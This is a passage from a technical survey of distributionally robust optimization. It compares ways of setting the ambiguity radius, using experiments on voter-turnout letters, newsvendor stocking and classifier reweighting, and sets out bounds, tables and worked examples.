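The dual also applies to votes, although they are not normally distributed. Suppose that turnout under each action equals its cost, and compare a policy that sends nothing with one that sends everyone the Neighbors letter. A radius of 0.2 allows turnout without a letter to fall from 30% to 5%, and a radius of 0.4 allows it to fall to zero. The worst-case reward at 0.4 is then −0.30 for sending nothing and about −0.36 for the Neighbors letter, which has a higher cost. Sending nothing has the smallest variance and the smallest cost of the five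 actions, and both favour it when the radius is large.

### Results in the held-out cities

Blanchet and colleagues left out each of the 101 cities in turn, trained policies on the other 100, and estimated the average reward per voter in the city they had left out. The ordinary policy (δ = 0) had an average reward of 0.0386 across cities, so turnout exceeded the costs by almost 4 percentage points, but its reward in the worst city was −0.2844. The robust policies had similar averages, slightly higher at δ = 0.1, and did better in their worst cities.

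| Radius δ in training | Standard deviation across cities | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 0.0991 | −0.1104 | −0.0686 | −0.0358 |
| 0.1 | 0.0989 | −0.1007 | −0.0489 | −0.0223 |
| 0.2 | 0.0895 | −0.0785 | −0.0518 | −0.0217 |
| 0.3 | 0.0864 | −0.0677 | −0.0407 | −0.0190 |
| 0.4 | 0.0863 | −0.0677 | −0.0429 | −0.0202 |

Raising δ from 0 to 0.3 increased the 5th percentile by more than 4 percentage points, but raising it to 0.4 brought no further gain. In one example, a tree trained at 0.4 would send letters to almost nobody except voters born around 1917 or earlier or living in households of about six or more. Blanchet and colleagues call such a policy almost degenerate and describe policies trained with too large a radius as over-conservative.

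Part of the improvement may come from the way the scores were measured. More than half the voters in each city had received nothing, so the score for a policy of sending nothing is fairly precise. Only a ninth had received any particular letter. In a city with 1,000 voters, the random error in the score would be about 0.02 for a policy that sends nothing and about 0.05 for one that sends everyone the Neighbors letter. Switching from letters to nothing would therefore make the scores steadier, with fewer very bad ones, even if the true results varied just as much.

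### When the trained and actual shifts differ

Blanchet and colleagues used a simulation to test what happens when δ is wrong. The rewards of its three actions had standard deviations of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.4, and the robust policy chose the steadiest action more often than the ordinary policy did. The researchers trained the robust policy on 2,500 records with δ fixed at 0.2, then computed its worst-case value at test radii from 0.02 to 0.4, averaging the results over 1,000 repetitions.

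| Test radius | Ordinary policy | Robust policy trained at δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2141 | 0.2164 |
| 0.10 | 0.1546 | 0.1574 |
| 0.20 | 0.1132 | 0.1170 |
| 0.40 | 0.0601 | 0.0646 |

The robust policy was ahead at every test radius, whether the trained radius was ten times too large or half as large as it should have been. The advantage was small but much bigger than the simulation's random error. At a test radius of 0.2, it grew to 0.015 with only 500 training records, so some of the benefit probably came from reduced overfitting. The paper also suggests this explanation for the gain at small shifts.

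In the simulation, training with one moderate radius did better than training with none across a range of shifts. Blanchet and colleagues conclude that their method is insensitive to the training radius, but the simulation held that radius at 0.2 throughout, so it could not show how a policy trained at 0.02 or 0.4 would have done. When discussing the voting data, they write that performance depends substantially on the radius δ, and the result for the tree trained at 0.4 supports this.

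The simulation also evaluated each policy on 100 test sets, each shifted in a random direction to a fixed divergence from the source. At a radius of 0.4, the robust policy's lowest average reward on any test set was 0.233, compared with 0.231 for the ordinary policy. The robust policy's worst-case value at the same radius was 0.065. Almost none of the distributions at that distance were close to as harmful as the one the policy was designed for. If real cities differ in directions unrelated to the reward, a learner that sets δ to the true divergence will still be over-conservative.

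### Estimating the radius from differences between cities

To measure how much cities differ, Blanchet and colleagues randomly set aside 20% of the 100 training cities, estimated the KL divergence of the voters in those cities from the voters in the other 80%, and repeated this 100 times with new random splits. About 90% of the estimates were below 0.2. If we assume the next city will differ in the same way, we could therefore set δ to about 0.2.

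The calculation splits the divergence into two parts:

KL(Q, P) = KL between the two distributions of voters' features + average, over voters in Q, of the KL between their responses given those features

The first part measures covariate shift. Computing it directly would give an infinite value if even one birth year appeared only among the held-out voters, so the researchers sorted birth years into five groups and household sizes into four, and computed the divergence in these demographic features separately from the divergence in past voting. The second part measures concept shift, which the researchers estimated by fitting a separate logistic regression of voting on the features to each group of cities.

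Merging categories can never raise a KL divergence and usually lowers it, so the figure of 0.2 depends partly on how coarse the groups are. A more serious problem is that the estimates compare pools of about 20 cities with the rest, while the policy will be used in a single city. Differences among cities partly cancel in a pool. Suppose turnout is 30% in the training cities, 20% in half of the held-out cities and 40% in the other half. If the cities are the same size, the held-out pool also has a turnout of 30% and a divergence of zero, although each held-out city has a divergence between 0.02 and 0.03. Holding out single cities would match the task better, though the estimates would be noisier.

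Such an estimate can also be too large for this purpose. If a new city has more large households, the divergence rises even if household size is unrelated to how people vote. The worst-case calculation then uses the whole radius to lower the reward. A radius of 0.2 between two groups of cities may reflect differences in age and past voting that change turnout by a few points, but the calculation will assume a fall from 30% to 5%.

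Even an accurate estimate describes only differences among Michigan cities in a single election. Voters in another state, or in a presidential election, could differ in ways that no split of these records would show. Blanchet and colleagues describe the choice of δ as more a managerial decision than a scientific procedure.

### Setting the radius by what it costs

Their other method chooses the radius δ based on how much value the decision-maker will give up for robustness. The learner computes the best worst-case value at each of a range of radii and subtracts it from the best value with no shift. The decision-maker states a premium, such as 5 cents of profit per customer, and takes the largest δ at which the difference is no more than that premium.

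In the example with two actions, the best value without a shift is 0.30. A premium of 0.10 permits any radius at which some action still has a worst-case value of at least 0.20, and the largest such radius is about 0.008. At that radius the learner still chooses the more variable action, so it gives up no value and gains no protection. A premium of 0.20 permits a radius of 0.125, at which the learner switches to the steadier action. If no shift occurs, it gets 0.20 instead of 0.30.

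The learner with a premium of 0.20 has thus given up only 0.10. In general, the learner never gives up more than the premium. Blanchet and colleagues call the whole difference the price of robustness, but it has two components. One is the reward the learner forgoes by choosing a more cautious policy, which is the price of robustness in the sense used so far. The other is the harm the worst shift would do to that policy, which the learner does not suffer if no shift occurs.

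On the voting data, the robust policies' estimated average reward with no shift was nearly constant for training radii from 0 to 0.4, probably in part because the artificial costs give every action a similar mean reward. Their worst-case value at a test radius of 0.2 rose as the training radius increased to about 0.2, then levelled off. A decision-maker who looked only at the loss in average reward would have had no reason to stop increasing the radius before 0.4, where the policy sent almost no letters.

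The premium method also does not account for how much the new city is likely to differ. A campaign willing to accept a large premium would select a large radius even for a neighbouring suburb, and one willing to accept only a small premium would select a small radius even for a city in another country. The method suits a decision-maker who cannot say anything about the next environment but knows how much loss they can accept. When records from several environments exist, the decision-maker can check the two methods against each other, since a premium that permits a δ of 0.02 will not protect against shifts that have typically been ten times as large.

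### Choosing the set by its sensitivity to small shifts

Both methods assume that the ambiguity set is a KL ball and ask only how large to make it. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Is a Multi-Objective Problem*, argue that the choice of set and the choice of size should both follow from how a decision responds to small shifts. They define a decision's worst-case sensitivity as the rate at which its worst-case expected cost starts to rise as the set grows from nothing:

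sensitivity = the limit, as ε shrinks to 0, of (worst-case expected cost over a set of size ε − expected cost with no shift) / g(ε)

The function g puts different kinds of sets on a suitable scale. For a KL ball, g(ε) can be √(2ε), and the sensitivity is then the standard deviation of the cost. The formula for normal rewards fits this form exactly, and the two actions in the example have sensitivities of 0.8 and 0.2.

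Gotoh and colleagues show that for small sets, DRO nearly minimises the expected cost plus g(ε) times the sensitivity. Varying the radius therefore traces out a frontier of decisions, each with almost the lowest expected cost possible for its sensitivity. They propose choosing the radius by looking at that frontier. In the example, the decision-maker would see that giving up 0.10 of average reward cuts the sensitivity from 0.8 to 0.2, and could decide whether that is worthwhile without guessing a KL divergence. Gotoh and colleagues object to setting the radius by a confidence level such as 95%, because that level may be unrelated to good performance on new data. They also object to choosing the radius that gives the best average on held-out data, because this ignores sensitivity and tends to produce decisions that are not robust enough.

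The sensitivity depends on the type of set. For a ball based on total variation, which measures how much probability must move to turn one distribution into another, it is the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward. A Wasserstein ball instead responds to small movements in the outcomes themselves. A person either votes or does not, so the gap in reward is 1 for all five actions, and a small total variation ball would lower the worst-case value of each action by the same amount and leave their ranking unchanged. In a KL ball, sending nothing has an advantage because its reward has a standard deviation of about 0.46, compared with 0.49 for the Neighbors letter. At small radii, the robust policy's leaning towards sending nothing therefore comes from both the choice of KL divergence and the wish to be cautious.

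Worst-case sensitivity describes only small shifts. At a radius of δ = 0.4, subtracting √(2δ) standard deviations from a turnout of 30% gives a negative turnout, so the approximation is meaningless there. The frontier also does not show how likely any shift is. It is useful in practice because the decision-maker has to consider which errors would do the most damage before choosing an uncertainty set, rather than picking a ball for mathematical convenience.

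### Separate radii for covariate and concept shift

A single KL ball lets the adversary use the whole radius on whichever kind of shift does the most harm. Later methods for contextual bandits use separate radii for covariate shift and concept shift, which rules out many of the distributions that make a single ball so pessimistic.

Suppose half the people in the training cities are regular voters with a turnout of 50%, and the other half are occasional voters with a turnout of 10%, so the average is 30%. If both groups behave the same way in the new city, only the mix can change. A radius of 0.2 then allows the share of regular voters to fall from 50% to about 20%, and the lowest possible turnout is about 18%. A single ball with the same radius allows a turnout of 5%, because it also allows for regular voters to stop voting. The calculation that gave the estimate of 0.2 from the Michigan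 cities already divides the divergence into a part for the mix and a part for how each group behaves, so a learner could set a radius for each from the same records.

A campaign can often do better still, because electoral rolls list the new city's voters, and much of the information the decision tree uses, before any letters go out. The learner can then reweight the training records to match those voters, as the bank could with its applicants, so it needs no allowance for an unknown mix. It still has to guard against a change in how people respond, and it has no evidence about that change until after the first letters go out. A campaign that mails in stages could revise the radius as responses arrive.

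## Stocking goods when the size of a demand shift is misjudged

A shop usually has to order stock before it knows how much its customers will buy. In the simplest version of this decision, the newsvendor problem, each unsold unit costs h and each unit of unmet demand costs b. *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) notes that the best order is the b/(b + h) quantile of target demand, the quantity that covers demand with that probability. If a shortage costs 5 per unit and a leftover costs 1, the shop should order enough to meet demand five times out of six. Past sales show this quantile only for source demand.

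Li and colleagues used a newsvendor problem with two products, and a larger problem with ten stores, to test what happens when a learner misjudges the size of a demand shift. They fixed the true shift and set the assumed one below, at and above it, whereas the simulation accompanying the voting study kept the assumed radius at 0.2 and varied the true shift. The experiments also provide a check on the bound they derived for target loss, which depends on the radius.

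### Radii for sampling error and radii for shift

Most guarantees for DRO use a radius that shrinks as the sample grows. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) draws a ball around the training sample and proves guarantees for finite samples. These guarantees only require the ball to contain the source distribution with high probability. When each record has d numbers, with d above 2, the necessary radius shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of records. With ten stores (d = 10), halving the radius would take about a thousand times as much data. Later researchers found conditions under which four times as much data is enough to halve it.

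Other results, including those of Lee and Raginsky in 2018, apply even when the radius does not shrink, but their criterion is a decision's worst expected loss over the whole ball. The voting simulation showed that this loss can be far from typical.

Li and colleagues point out that the bounds in both groups only get worse as the radius grows. Choosing a radius by these bounds would therefore mean picking the smallest one available. A bound can show a benefit from a larger radius only if it measures the loss on one particular target, inside or outside the ball.

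### A bound on target loss

Suppose the loss changes by at most L when the outcome moves by one unit. For a newsvendor with one product, L is the larger of b and h. Let D be the Wasserstein distance from the source to the target, and let r be the radius of the Wasserstein ball around the source. Suppose for now that the learner has unlimited source data. W(x) is the worst expected loss of decision x over the ball. J_S and J_T are the lowest expected losses achievable on the source and on the target.

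If D is greater than r, the target lies outside the ball. Mixing the target and the source, with a share of r/D for the target, gives a distribution at distance r from the source and D − r from the target. This mixture is in the ball, so the expected loss of DRO's decision under it is at most W(DRO's decision). Moving the rest of the way to the target adds at most L for each unit of distance:

target loss of DRO's decision ≤ W(DRO's decision) + L · max(D − r, 0)

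DRO chose its decision to make W as low as possible, so W is no higher for that decision than for the best decision on the source. Call the latter x_S, and define the penalty as the amount by which the worst case exceeds the source loss for x_S:

penalty(r) = W(x_S) − J_S

Replacing W(DRO's decision) with J_S + penalty(r) and subtracting J_T from both sides gives

excess loss of DRO ≤ L · max(D − r, 0) + penalty(r) + (J_S − J_T) + sampling error

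The last term appears when the learner has a finite sample. It shrinks as 1/√n and does not depend on r. The gap J_S − J_T is the same for every method, and is negative if the target problem is harder than the source problem.

Ordinary training has a radius of zero and no penalty:

excess loss of ordinary training ≤ L · D + (J_S − J_T) + sampling error

Each unit increase in the radius r raises the penalty by at most L and, until r reaches the true distance D, lowers the shift term by L. Beyond D, the shift term is zero and only the penalty can grow. The bound is therefore lowest at r = D, though other radii may give the same value. The more slowly the penalty grows, the further this minimum falls below the bound for ordinary training.

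For the newsvendor, DRO may give the same order as ordinary training at every radius. This happens when demand has no upper limit and shortages cost more than leftovers. The adversary then does the most damage by raising demand that already exceeds the order, which adds b, the cost of each unit short, to the expected loss for each unit of radius. This increase is the same for every order, so the best order doesn't change. Li and colleagues take this result from Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn.

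Besbes, Ma and Mouchtaki (2022) reached a compatible conclusion in a different way in *Beyond IID*. With unlimited data, the worst excess loss of ordinary training on the newsvendor problem grows in proportion to the size of the shift, measured in Wasserstein distance. Even a method that is given the shift's size cannot improve on that rate, though it might reduce the loss by a constant factor.

The bound above does not apply to pricing, because revenue jumps when a customer's valuation crosses the price, and no finite L can account for that jump. If every past customer would have paid up to 10 dollars, ordinary training sets the price at 10 dollars, and revenue falls to zero if the next customers will pay at most 9.99. A price of 9.50 would have earned 50 cents less per sale from the past customers, but the new ones would still buy. Besbes and colleagues proved that lowering the price by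 a suitable factor makes the excess loss shrink towards zero as the shift does, which ordinary training cannot guarantee.

### How the bound differs from the actual loss

Li and colleagues illustrate their bound with an example that involves no randomness. The learner picks x between 0 and 1, and its loss is |1 − x·z|. In the source z is always 1, so ordinary training picks x = 1 and has no loss. In the target z is always some other number a. Here L is 1, D is |a − 1|, and the penalty equals r. The first two terms of the bound are therefore

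max(D − r, 0) + r = the larger of D and r

No radius makes this smaller than D, the value for ordinary training, and a radius above D makes it larger.

The decision behaves differently. The adversary does the most harm by moving z downwards, and the worst expected loss of x over the ball is

1 − x + x·r = 1 − x·(1 − r)

If r is below 1, this is lowest at x = 1, so DRO makes the same decision as ordinary training. With a radius of 0.5 and a target at 1.2, the bound is 0.5 for DRO and 0.2 for ordinary training, yet both methods have a loss of 0.2. If r is above 1, DRO switches to x = 0, where the loss is 1 for every z. With a radius of 2 and a target at 3, this halves the loss from 2 to 1, but the bound is still 2.

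A higher bound does not imply a worse decision, and the decision can improve greatly while the bound stays the same. The bound guarantees that the loss will not exceed a certain level and describes a trade-off that comes with any choice of radius, but it alone cannot show that one radius will do better than another.

### Robust satisficing

A different approach does without a ball. In robust satisficing, which Long, Sim and Zhou introduced in 2023, the decision-maker states an acceptable loss τ, slightly above the lowest average loss on the training data. The method then looks for the decision with the smallest number k such that, for every distribution P,

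E_P[loss] ≤ τ + k · (distance from P to the training sample)

The number k, called the fragility, limits how fast the expected loss can rise above the acceptable level as the distribution moves away from the training data. In *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, Li, Xu and Zhan (2024) proved that the fragility never has to exceed L and showed how to check the condition without going through every distribution. For each training record, the learner finds the outcome that maximises the loss minus k times the distance from that record. The average of these maxima must be at most τ.

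A manager may find τ easier to state than a radius, because accepting costs 5% above the minimum makes sense in a budget and a Wasserstein distance of 4 does not.

The bound for satisficing follows almost at once. Write τ as the lowest training loss plus a tolerance ε, and put the target in place of P:

excess loss of satisficing ≤ k · D + ε + (J_S − J_T) + sampling error

In Li, Xu and Zhan's earlier version of this bound, the sampling error shrank more slowly when each record contained more numbers, and a larger tolerance brought no benefit. The new version removes both defects. Raising ε increases the second term but can reduce k, so it may lower the sum if D is large.

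DRO's bound subtracts r from the distance, while the satisficing bound multiplies the whole distance by a smaller number. In the one-point example, satisficing with a tolerance of ε gives x = 1 − ε and a fragility of 1 − ε. The table shows the excess loss for four targets, with the bound in brackets.

| Target a | Distance D | Ordinary training | DRO, r = 0.5 | DRO, r = 2 | Satisficing, ε = 0.6 |
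|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 (0) | 0 (0.5) | 1 (2) | 0.6 (0.6) |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 (0.2) | 0.2 (0.5) | 1 (2) | 0.52 (0.68) |
| 3 | 2 | 2 (2) | 2 (2) | 1 (2) | 0.2 (1.4) |
| −1 | 2 | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 0 (1) | 0.4 (0.4) |

Satisficing does well at 3 partly by luck, since the best decision there is x = 1/3 and it chose 0.4.

Satisficing and DRO can give the same solution. Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, prove that in convex problems, under mild conditions, some satisficing solution is also the DRO solution for some radius. In their example, which places a service hub among customers on a map, accepting a cost 4% above the minimum gave the same location as DRO with a radius of 0.1. *From Optimization to Satisficing* (2026) finds a similar equivalence in the design of selling mechanisms. In the one-point example, the matching radius is exactly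 1. At that radius, every x has a worst-case loss of 1, so DRO ranks them all equally.

If each method can reproduce the other's decisions, comparing them mostly means comparing ways of choosing the setting. Li and colleagues accept this and ask which method makes better use of the same partial knowledge about a shift.

### Knowing the size or knowing the direction

Suppose a retailer knows how far demand will move but not in which direction. DRO can use that distance as the radius of its ball. For satisficing, Li and colleagues set the acceptable loss to the worst expected loss that the ordinary decision could have over the same ball. The penalties in the two bounds are then nearly equal. DRO's shift term is zero because the target distribution lies in the ball, while satisficing still has a shift term of k · D, so the bounds favour DRO.

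Now suppose the retailer knows the direction but has to guess the size. DRO sets its radius to the guessed size and protects against shifts in all directions. Satisficing takes as its acceptable loss what the ordinary decision would lose at the guessed target. This is no higher than the worst loss over the ball and may be much lower, so satisficing has the smaller penalty. It also has the smaller shift term if the guess is low enough, namely if

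guessed distance / true distance ≤ 1 − k/L

If L is 5 and the fragility is 3, the satisficing shift term is no larger than the DRO term only when the guessed distance is at most 40% of the true distance. If the true distance is 10 and the guess is 2, the shift term is 5 × (10 − 2) = 40 for DRO and 3 × 10 = 30 for satisficing. If the guess is 6 and the fragility is the same, the DRO term falls to 5 × (10 − 6) = 20 and the satisficing term stays at 30.

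When the assumed shift is at least as large as the true shift, DRO's shift term is zero but its penalty is larger, so the bounds do not show which method is better. The one exception is when demand moves in the direction that most harms the ordinary decision. The penalties are then equal, and the bounds favour DRO unless the assumed shift is far too small.

These comparisons use upper bounds on the loss, which can rank methods differently from the loss itself. In the last row of the table, for example, DRO with a radius of 2 has a higher bound than satisficing but a lower loss.

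### Two products sharing one warehouse

In the first experiment, both products have normally distributed demand with a mean of 50, a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.3. Each leftover unit costs 1, and each unit short costs 3 for product 1 and 5 for product 2. The warehouse holds 105 units in total. With plenty of source data, ordinary training leads to orders of about 51.3 units of product 1 and 51.9 of product 2, which leaves less than 2 units of free space. Increasing one order by more than that means reducing the other.

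As explained earlier, an unrestricted Wasserstein ball would make DRO identical to ordinary training. Li and colleagues therefore allowed only normal distributions with the same spread and correlation, whose means lie within r of the estimated source means. The adversary can then change a product's demand only by shifting its whole distribution.

When r is 16 or more, DRO balances two bad cases, one where demand rises for both products and one where it rises for product 1 and falls for product 2. Moving a unit of space from product 1 to product 2 lowers the loss by 2 in the first case and raises it by 4 in the second. DRO makes the two losses equal by ordering about 50 + 0.44r units of product 2 and filling the remaining space with product 1. The table shows the resulting expected losses if mean demand rises by 16 for one product and does not change for the other.

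| Assumed size of shift | Order for product 1 | Order for product 2 | Loss if product 2 rises by 16 | Loss if product 1 rises by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 51.3 | 51.9 | 73 | 47 |
| 16 (correct) | 47.9 | 57.1 | 51 | 61 |
| 32 | 40.8 | 64.2 | 38 | 90 |
| 64 | 26.5 | 78.5 | 83 | 147 |

The warehouse is too small for either target, and no order could bring the loss below about 37. When demand rises for product 2, assuming twice the true shift brings the loss very close to that minimum, while assuming the correct size gives a much higher loss. Because the ball covers shifts in every direction, DRO reserves some stock for shifts that do not occur, and an exaggerated radius happens to offset this effect. The bound is still lowest at the correct radius. When demand rises for product 1 instead, every radius in the table does harm because the extra protection goes to the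 wrong product.

In the simulation, Li and colleagues set the true shift to 16 and the assumed size to between one third of that and four times as much. They drew 50 directions in which mainly product 1 gained demand and 50 in which mainly product 2 did. The results have the same pattern as the table:

- When demand rose mainly for product 1, DRO with a small assumed shift stayed close to ordinary training and was sometimes slightly better. It got worse as the assumed size increased, and satisficing got worse faster.
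- When demand rose mainly for product 2, both robust methods could beat ordinary training even with a size that was much too small, and satisficing was sometimes the better of the two. DRO did better than satisficing once the assumed size exceeded the true one, but its losses rose again at the largest sizes.

A separate simulation gave both methods the correct shift size and drew 500 random directions for each size. DRO generally had lower losses than satisficing, as the bounds suggested. Its advantage over ordinary training grew with the size of the shift, although it still did worse than ordinary training in some directions. The extra stock of product 2 saved more when customers wanted it than it cost when they did not. Satisficing did worse than ordinary training overall, and the gap widened as shifts grew larger.

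The satisficing results need some caution because the chosen orders probably depend on any limit that the calculation placed on mean demand. If mean demand can rise without limit, shortages of both products eventually add about 5.8 to the loss per unit of shift, whatever the order. Every order then has the same fragility, so minimising fragility cannot determine which order to choose.

Some shifts do not affect the best order. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) constructs such a case from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, with a newsvendor who must divide limited capacity among groups of products. One of its shifts changes the items representing the groups to shirts, ankle boots and bags, but keeps each group's share of demand the same. The expected cost of every order is therefore unchanged, even though the pictures look quite different.

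### Ten stores and the price of stock

In the second experiment, the retailer can correct its mistakes. Each of its ten stores orders up to 40 units in advance. After demand is known, the stores can ship goods to one another or place emergency orders at 30 per unit. Demand at each store has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of about 7. Li and colleagues repeated the test with advance orders costing 5, 10 and 20 per unit.

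In the target, mean demand rises in a random combination of stores. The true size of the shift is 4, or about 1.3 extra units per store if spread evenly. The learner knows the shift's direction but not its size.

When the assumed size was too small, both robust methods generally had lower total costs than ordinary training, which ordered too little. Satisficing did better than DRO when the size was far too small, again consistent with the bounds. As the assumed size rose further above the true size, satisficing ordered steadily more and could end up worse than ordinary training. Overestimating the size made DRO do much worse than both other methods at a stock price of 5, but its disadvantage shrank as the price rose, and it could eventually outperform satisficing.

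Overestimating the shift harmed DRO most when surplus stock was cheapest. One more unit costs c and saves up to 30 if customers want it, so it is worth buying if the probability that it will replace an emergency order is more than c/30. That threshold is one in six at a price of 5 and two in three at a price of 20. If the stores could not share goods, a learner that knew the source distribution would order about 27 units per store at a price of 5 and 17 at a price of 20.

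A learner that plans for the worst case treats high demand as more likely than it is. When a unit of stock costs 5 and meeting a unit of demand is worth 30, the learner buys far more than any plausible demand would require. When a unit costs 20, surplus stock makes up a large part of the worst-case cost, so the learner buys less. Each surplus unit costs less in the first case, but there are many more of them.

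The breakdown of costs supports this explanation. At a price of 5, DRO's spending on advance orders rose quickly and then levelled off as the assumed shift grew. By then shipping and emergency orders cost almost nothing, so additional stock could save almost nothing more. Satisficing's advance orders rose almost linearly at every price, which cost little when stock was cheap and a lot when it was expensive.

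Li and colleagues also calculated the acceptable loss at which satisficing would have placed the same orders as DRO. At a price of 5, the acceptable loss they had used was well below this figure over most of the range, so satisficing was less cautious than DRO. At a price of 20, the loss they had used was above it, so satisficing was more cautious. The better method therefore changed with price largely because of the rules used to convert a guessed shift size into a setting, and a different rule could have changed which method did better.

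A retailer that cares most about very bad outcomes might still prefer satisficing here, because satisficing's 95th-percentile cost was below DRO's for most assumed sizes at all three prices. Repeating the experiment with a true shift of 3 gave broadly similar results. When planning stock, both robust methods approximated shipments and emergency orders with simple linear rules, which may account for some of DRO's excess cost.

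### Hedging against a wrong radius

Some methods try to limit the damage from a badly chosen setting. Tsang and Shehadeh (2024), in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, observe that the worst distribution in an ambiguity set is often implausible. For example, if a newsvendor knows only the mean and variance of demand, then in the worst case demand takes only two values. They minimise a weighted average of the ordinary training loss and the worst-case loss, with weight θ on the worst-case loss. In the one-point example, this has the same effect as multiplying the radius by θ, so choosing θ takes the same judgement as choosing the radius.

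*Newsvendor under Ambiguity and Misspecification* (2024) presents a method that also accounts for demand distributions outside the ambiguity set, but gives them less weight the further they are from it. A shop that slightly misjudges the mean of next year's demand therefore keeps some of its protection.

Kurtz and van Parys consider a range of radii instead of committing to one. For each radius, they measure the gap between a decision's worst-case cost and the lowest worst-case cost that any decision could have at that radius. They choose the decision whose largest gap is smallest. In the one-point example, with radii from 0 to 2, the method picks x = 0.5. Its worst-case loss is at most 0.5 above the best possible at every radius in the range. Ordinary training and DRO with a radius of 2 both have gaps of up to 1.

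The range still needs an upper end, which matters a great deal in this example. If the range runs from 0 to 10, the chosen x falls to 0.1 and the largest gap rises to 0.9, almost as bad as ignoring the source data. Kurtz and van Parys allow the acceptable gap to grow with the radius, so that remote possibilities count for less. The decision-maker again has to choose how fast it grows.

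## Reweighting training examples against a worst case

A well-chosen radius helps little if the ambiguity set has the wrong shape. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) studies classifiers trained against an adversary who can reweight the training examples within a limit. Hu and colleagues proved that, under common conditions, this training returns the classifier that is best for the source distribution, which is what ordinary training aims for.

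The adversary's limit is an f-divergence, a measure of difference between distributions that generalises the KL divergence. For a target Q and a source P,

D_f(Q, P) = the sum over all z of p(z) · f(q(z) / p(z))

Here f is a convex function that equals zero at 1, and the ratio q(z)/p(z) is the weight the adversary gives to example z. Choosing f(t) = t · log t gives the KL divergence, and f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared distance of the weights from 1.

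### Why the ranking of classifiers does not change

Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the expected loss is the error rate. Suppose also that a classifier is wrong on 10% of the source and the chi-squared limit is 1. The adversary does the most harm by giving each misclassified example a weight of 4 and every other example a weight of 2/3, which raises the error rate to 40%. These weights average 1, and their average squared distance from 1 is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 1, which is the limit.

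For a classifier that is wrong on 20% of the source, the most harmful weights are 3 and 1/2, and the error rate rises to 60%. In general, for a source error rate e and a limit δ,

worst-case error = the smaller of e + √(δ · e · (1 − e)) and 1

This worst-case error rises with e until it reaches 1, so the classifier with the lowest source error also has the lowest worst-case error. Hu and colleagues proved the same for every f-divergence and every class of models. A larger radius gives more classifiers a worst-case error of 1, which creates ties but does not reverse the order.

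The adversary weights each example only by whether the classifier got it wrong, so each classifier is evaluated on a different target distribution, built from its own mistakes. Two classifiers with the same error rate get the same worst-case score, even if one spreads its mistakes evenly and the other makes them all on one group of people.

### The role of the loss

Learners rarely train on the error rate, because a small change to a model usually leaves its error rate unchanged, which gives no indication of how to improve the model. They train instead on a smoother substitute such as log loss. Hu and colleagues prove two further theorems for this case.

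The first assumes that the learner knows the source distribution exactly and can choose any function as its model. For the usual substitute losses and a differentiable f, robust training then has a solution that labels each input the same way as the classifier with the lowest source error. In the earlier two-group example, guarding against a larger share of group B likewise moved the prediction from 0.1 towards 0.5 but never beyond it. If the learner had to name the more likely group, it would answer group A for every prediction below 0.5.

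This theorem is less damaging than it sounds, because a classifier that gives the best label for every input stays the best under any covariate shift. A learner with an unlimited model would therefore not need a different classifier. A limited model has to do worse on some inputs to do better on others, so the choice of target matters.

The second theorem covers limited models and finite data. For models with a single numerical output, any solution that robust training reaches is also a solution of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily. Under mild conditions, which always hold for the KL divergence, this steeper loss is just another substitute for the source error rate. In regression, where the learner is trained and judged on the same loss, the steeper loss can protect against a shift. A classifier judged by its error rate becomes more sensitive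 to outliers and is not guaranteed to make fewer mistakes after a shift.

### Giving whole groups a single weight

As a remedy, Hu and colleagues propose restricting the adversary. The user sorts the training examples into groups, for instance by class or by time and place of collection, and the adversary must give every example in a group the same weight. This assumes that the frequency of each group may change but the distribution of examples within it does not.

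Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the source. One classifier is wrong on 4% of the majority and 64% of the minority, and another is wrong on 20% of each group. With a chi-squared divergence limit of 1, an adversary who can only reweight groups can raise the minority's share to 40%.

| Classifier | Source error | Worst case, free weights | Worst case, one weight per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on 4% of the majority and 64% of the minority | 10% | 40% | 28% |
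| Wrong on 20% of both | 20% | 60% | 20% |

The radius is the same in both of the last two columns, but the restriction to groups reverses the ranking.

Hu and colleagues compared the methods in 12 tests on eight datasets, using a KL radius of 0.5. Training with free weights gave a higher source error than ordinary training in all 12 tests, and a higher error under the worst shift between groups in nine. In 11 tests, training with group weights gave a lower error under that shift than ordinary training did. On the Adult dataset of census records, group weights cut the error under the worst shift from 30.4% to 19.1%, but raised the source error from 15.3% to 18.7%. The tests used the same groups and radius as the training, so they do not show what happens when the user misjudges either.

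### What a larger radius does for hard examples

Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give a more favourable account of free reweighting. They treat the radius as a control over how well a model does on its hardest examples. For a chi-squared ball of radius δ, the worst-case loss equals

the minimum, over thresholds η, of √(1 + δ) · √(E_P[(loss − η)₊²]) + η

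where (loss − η)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds η, or zero if it does not. Only losses above the threshold count, and a larger radius puts more weight on the highest of them. A related measure, conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average loss on the worst-off fraction α of the source. It corresponds to an adversary who can give any example a weight of up to 1/α.

In one experiment, Duchi and Namkoong trained classifiers on 60,000 images of digits, nearly all handwritten and the rest typed. The training data did not indicate which were typed. The robust version used a chi-squared radius of 50, which equals 100 on the scale used above because their definition halves the divergence. The table gives the error rates on typed digits.

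| Typed share of training images | All digits, ordinary | All digits, robust | Digit 9, ordinary | Digit 9, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.4% | 16.8% | 30.1% | 26.0% |
| 0.17% | 11.1% | 9.5% | 19.0% | 10.8% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 5.2% | 10.7% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 3.4% | 0.6% |

The error on handwritten digits rose by at most 0.2 percentage points. However, when the training data contained no typed images, the robust classifier did worse than the ordinary one on the digit 6.

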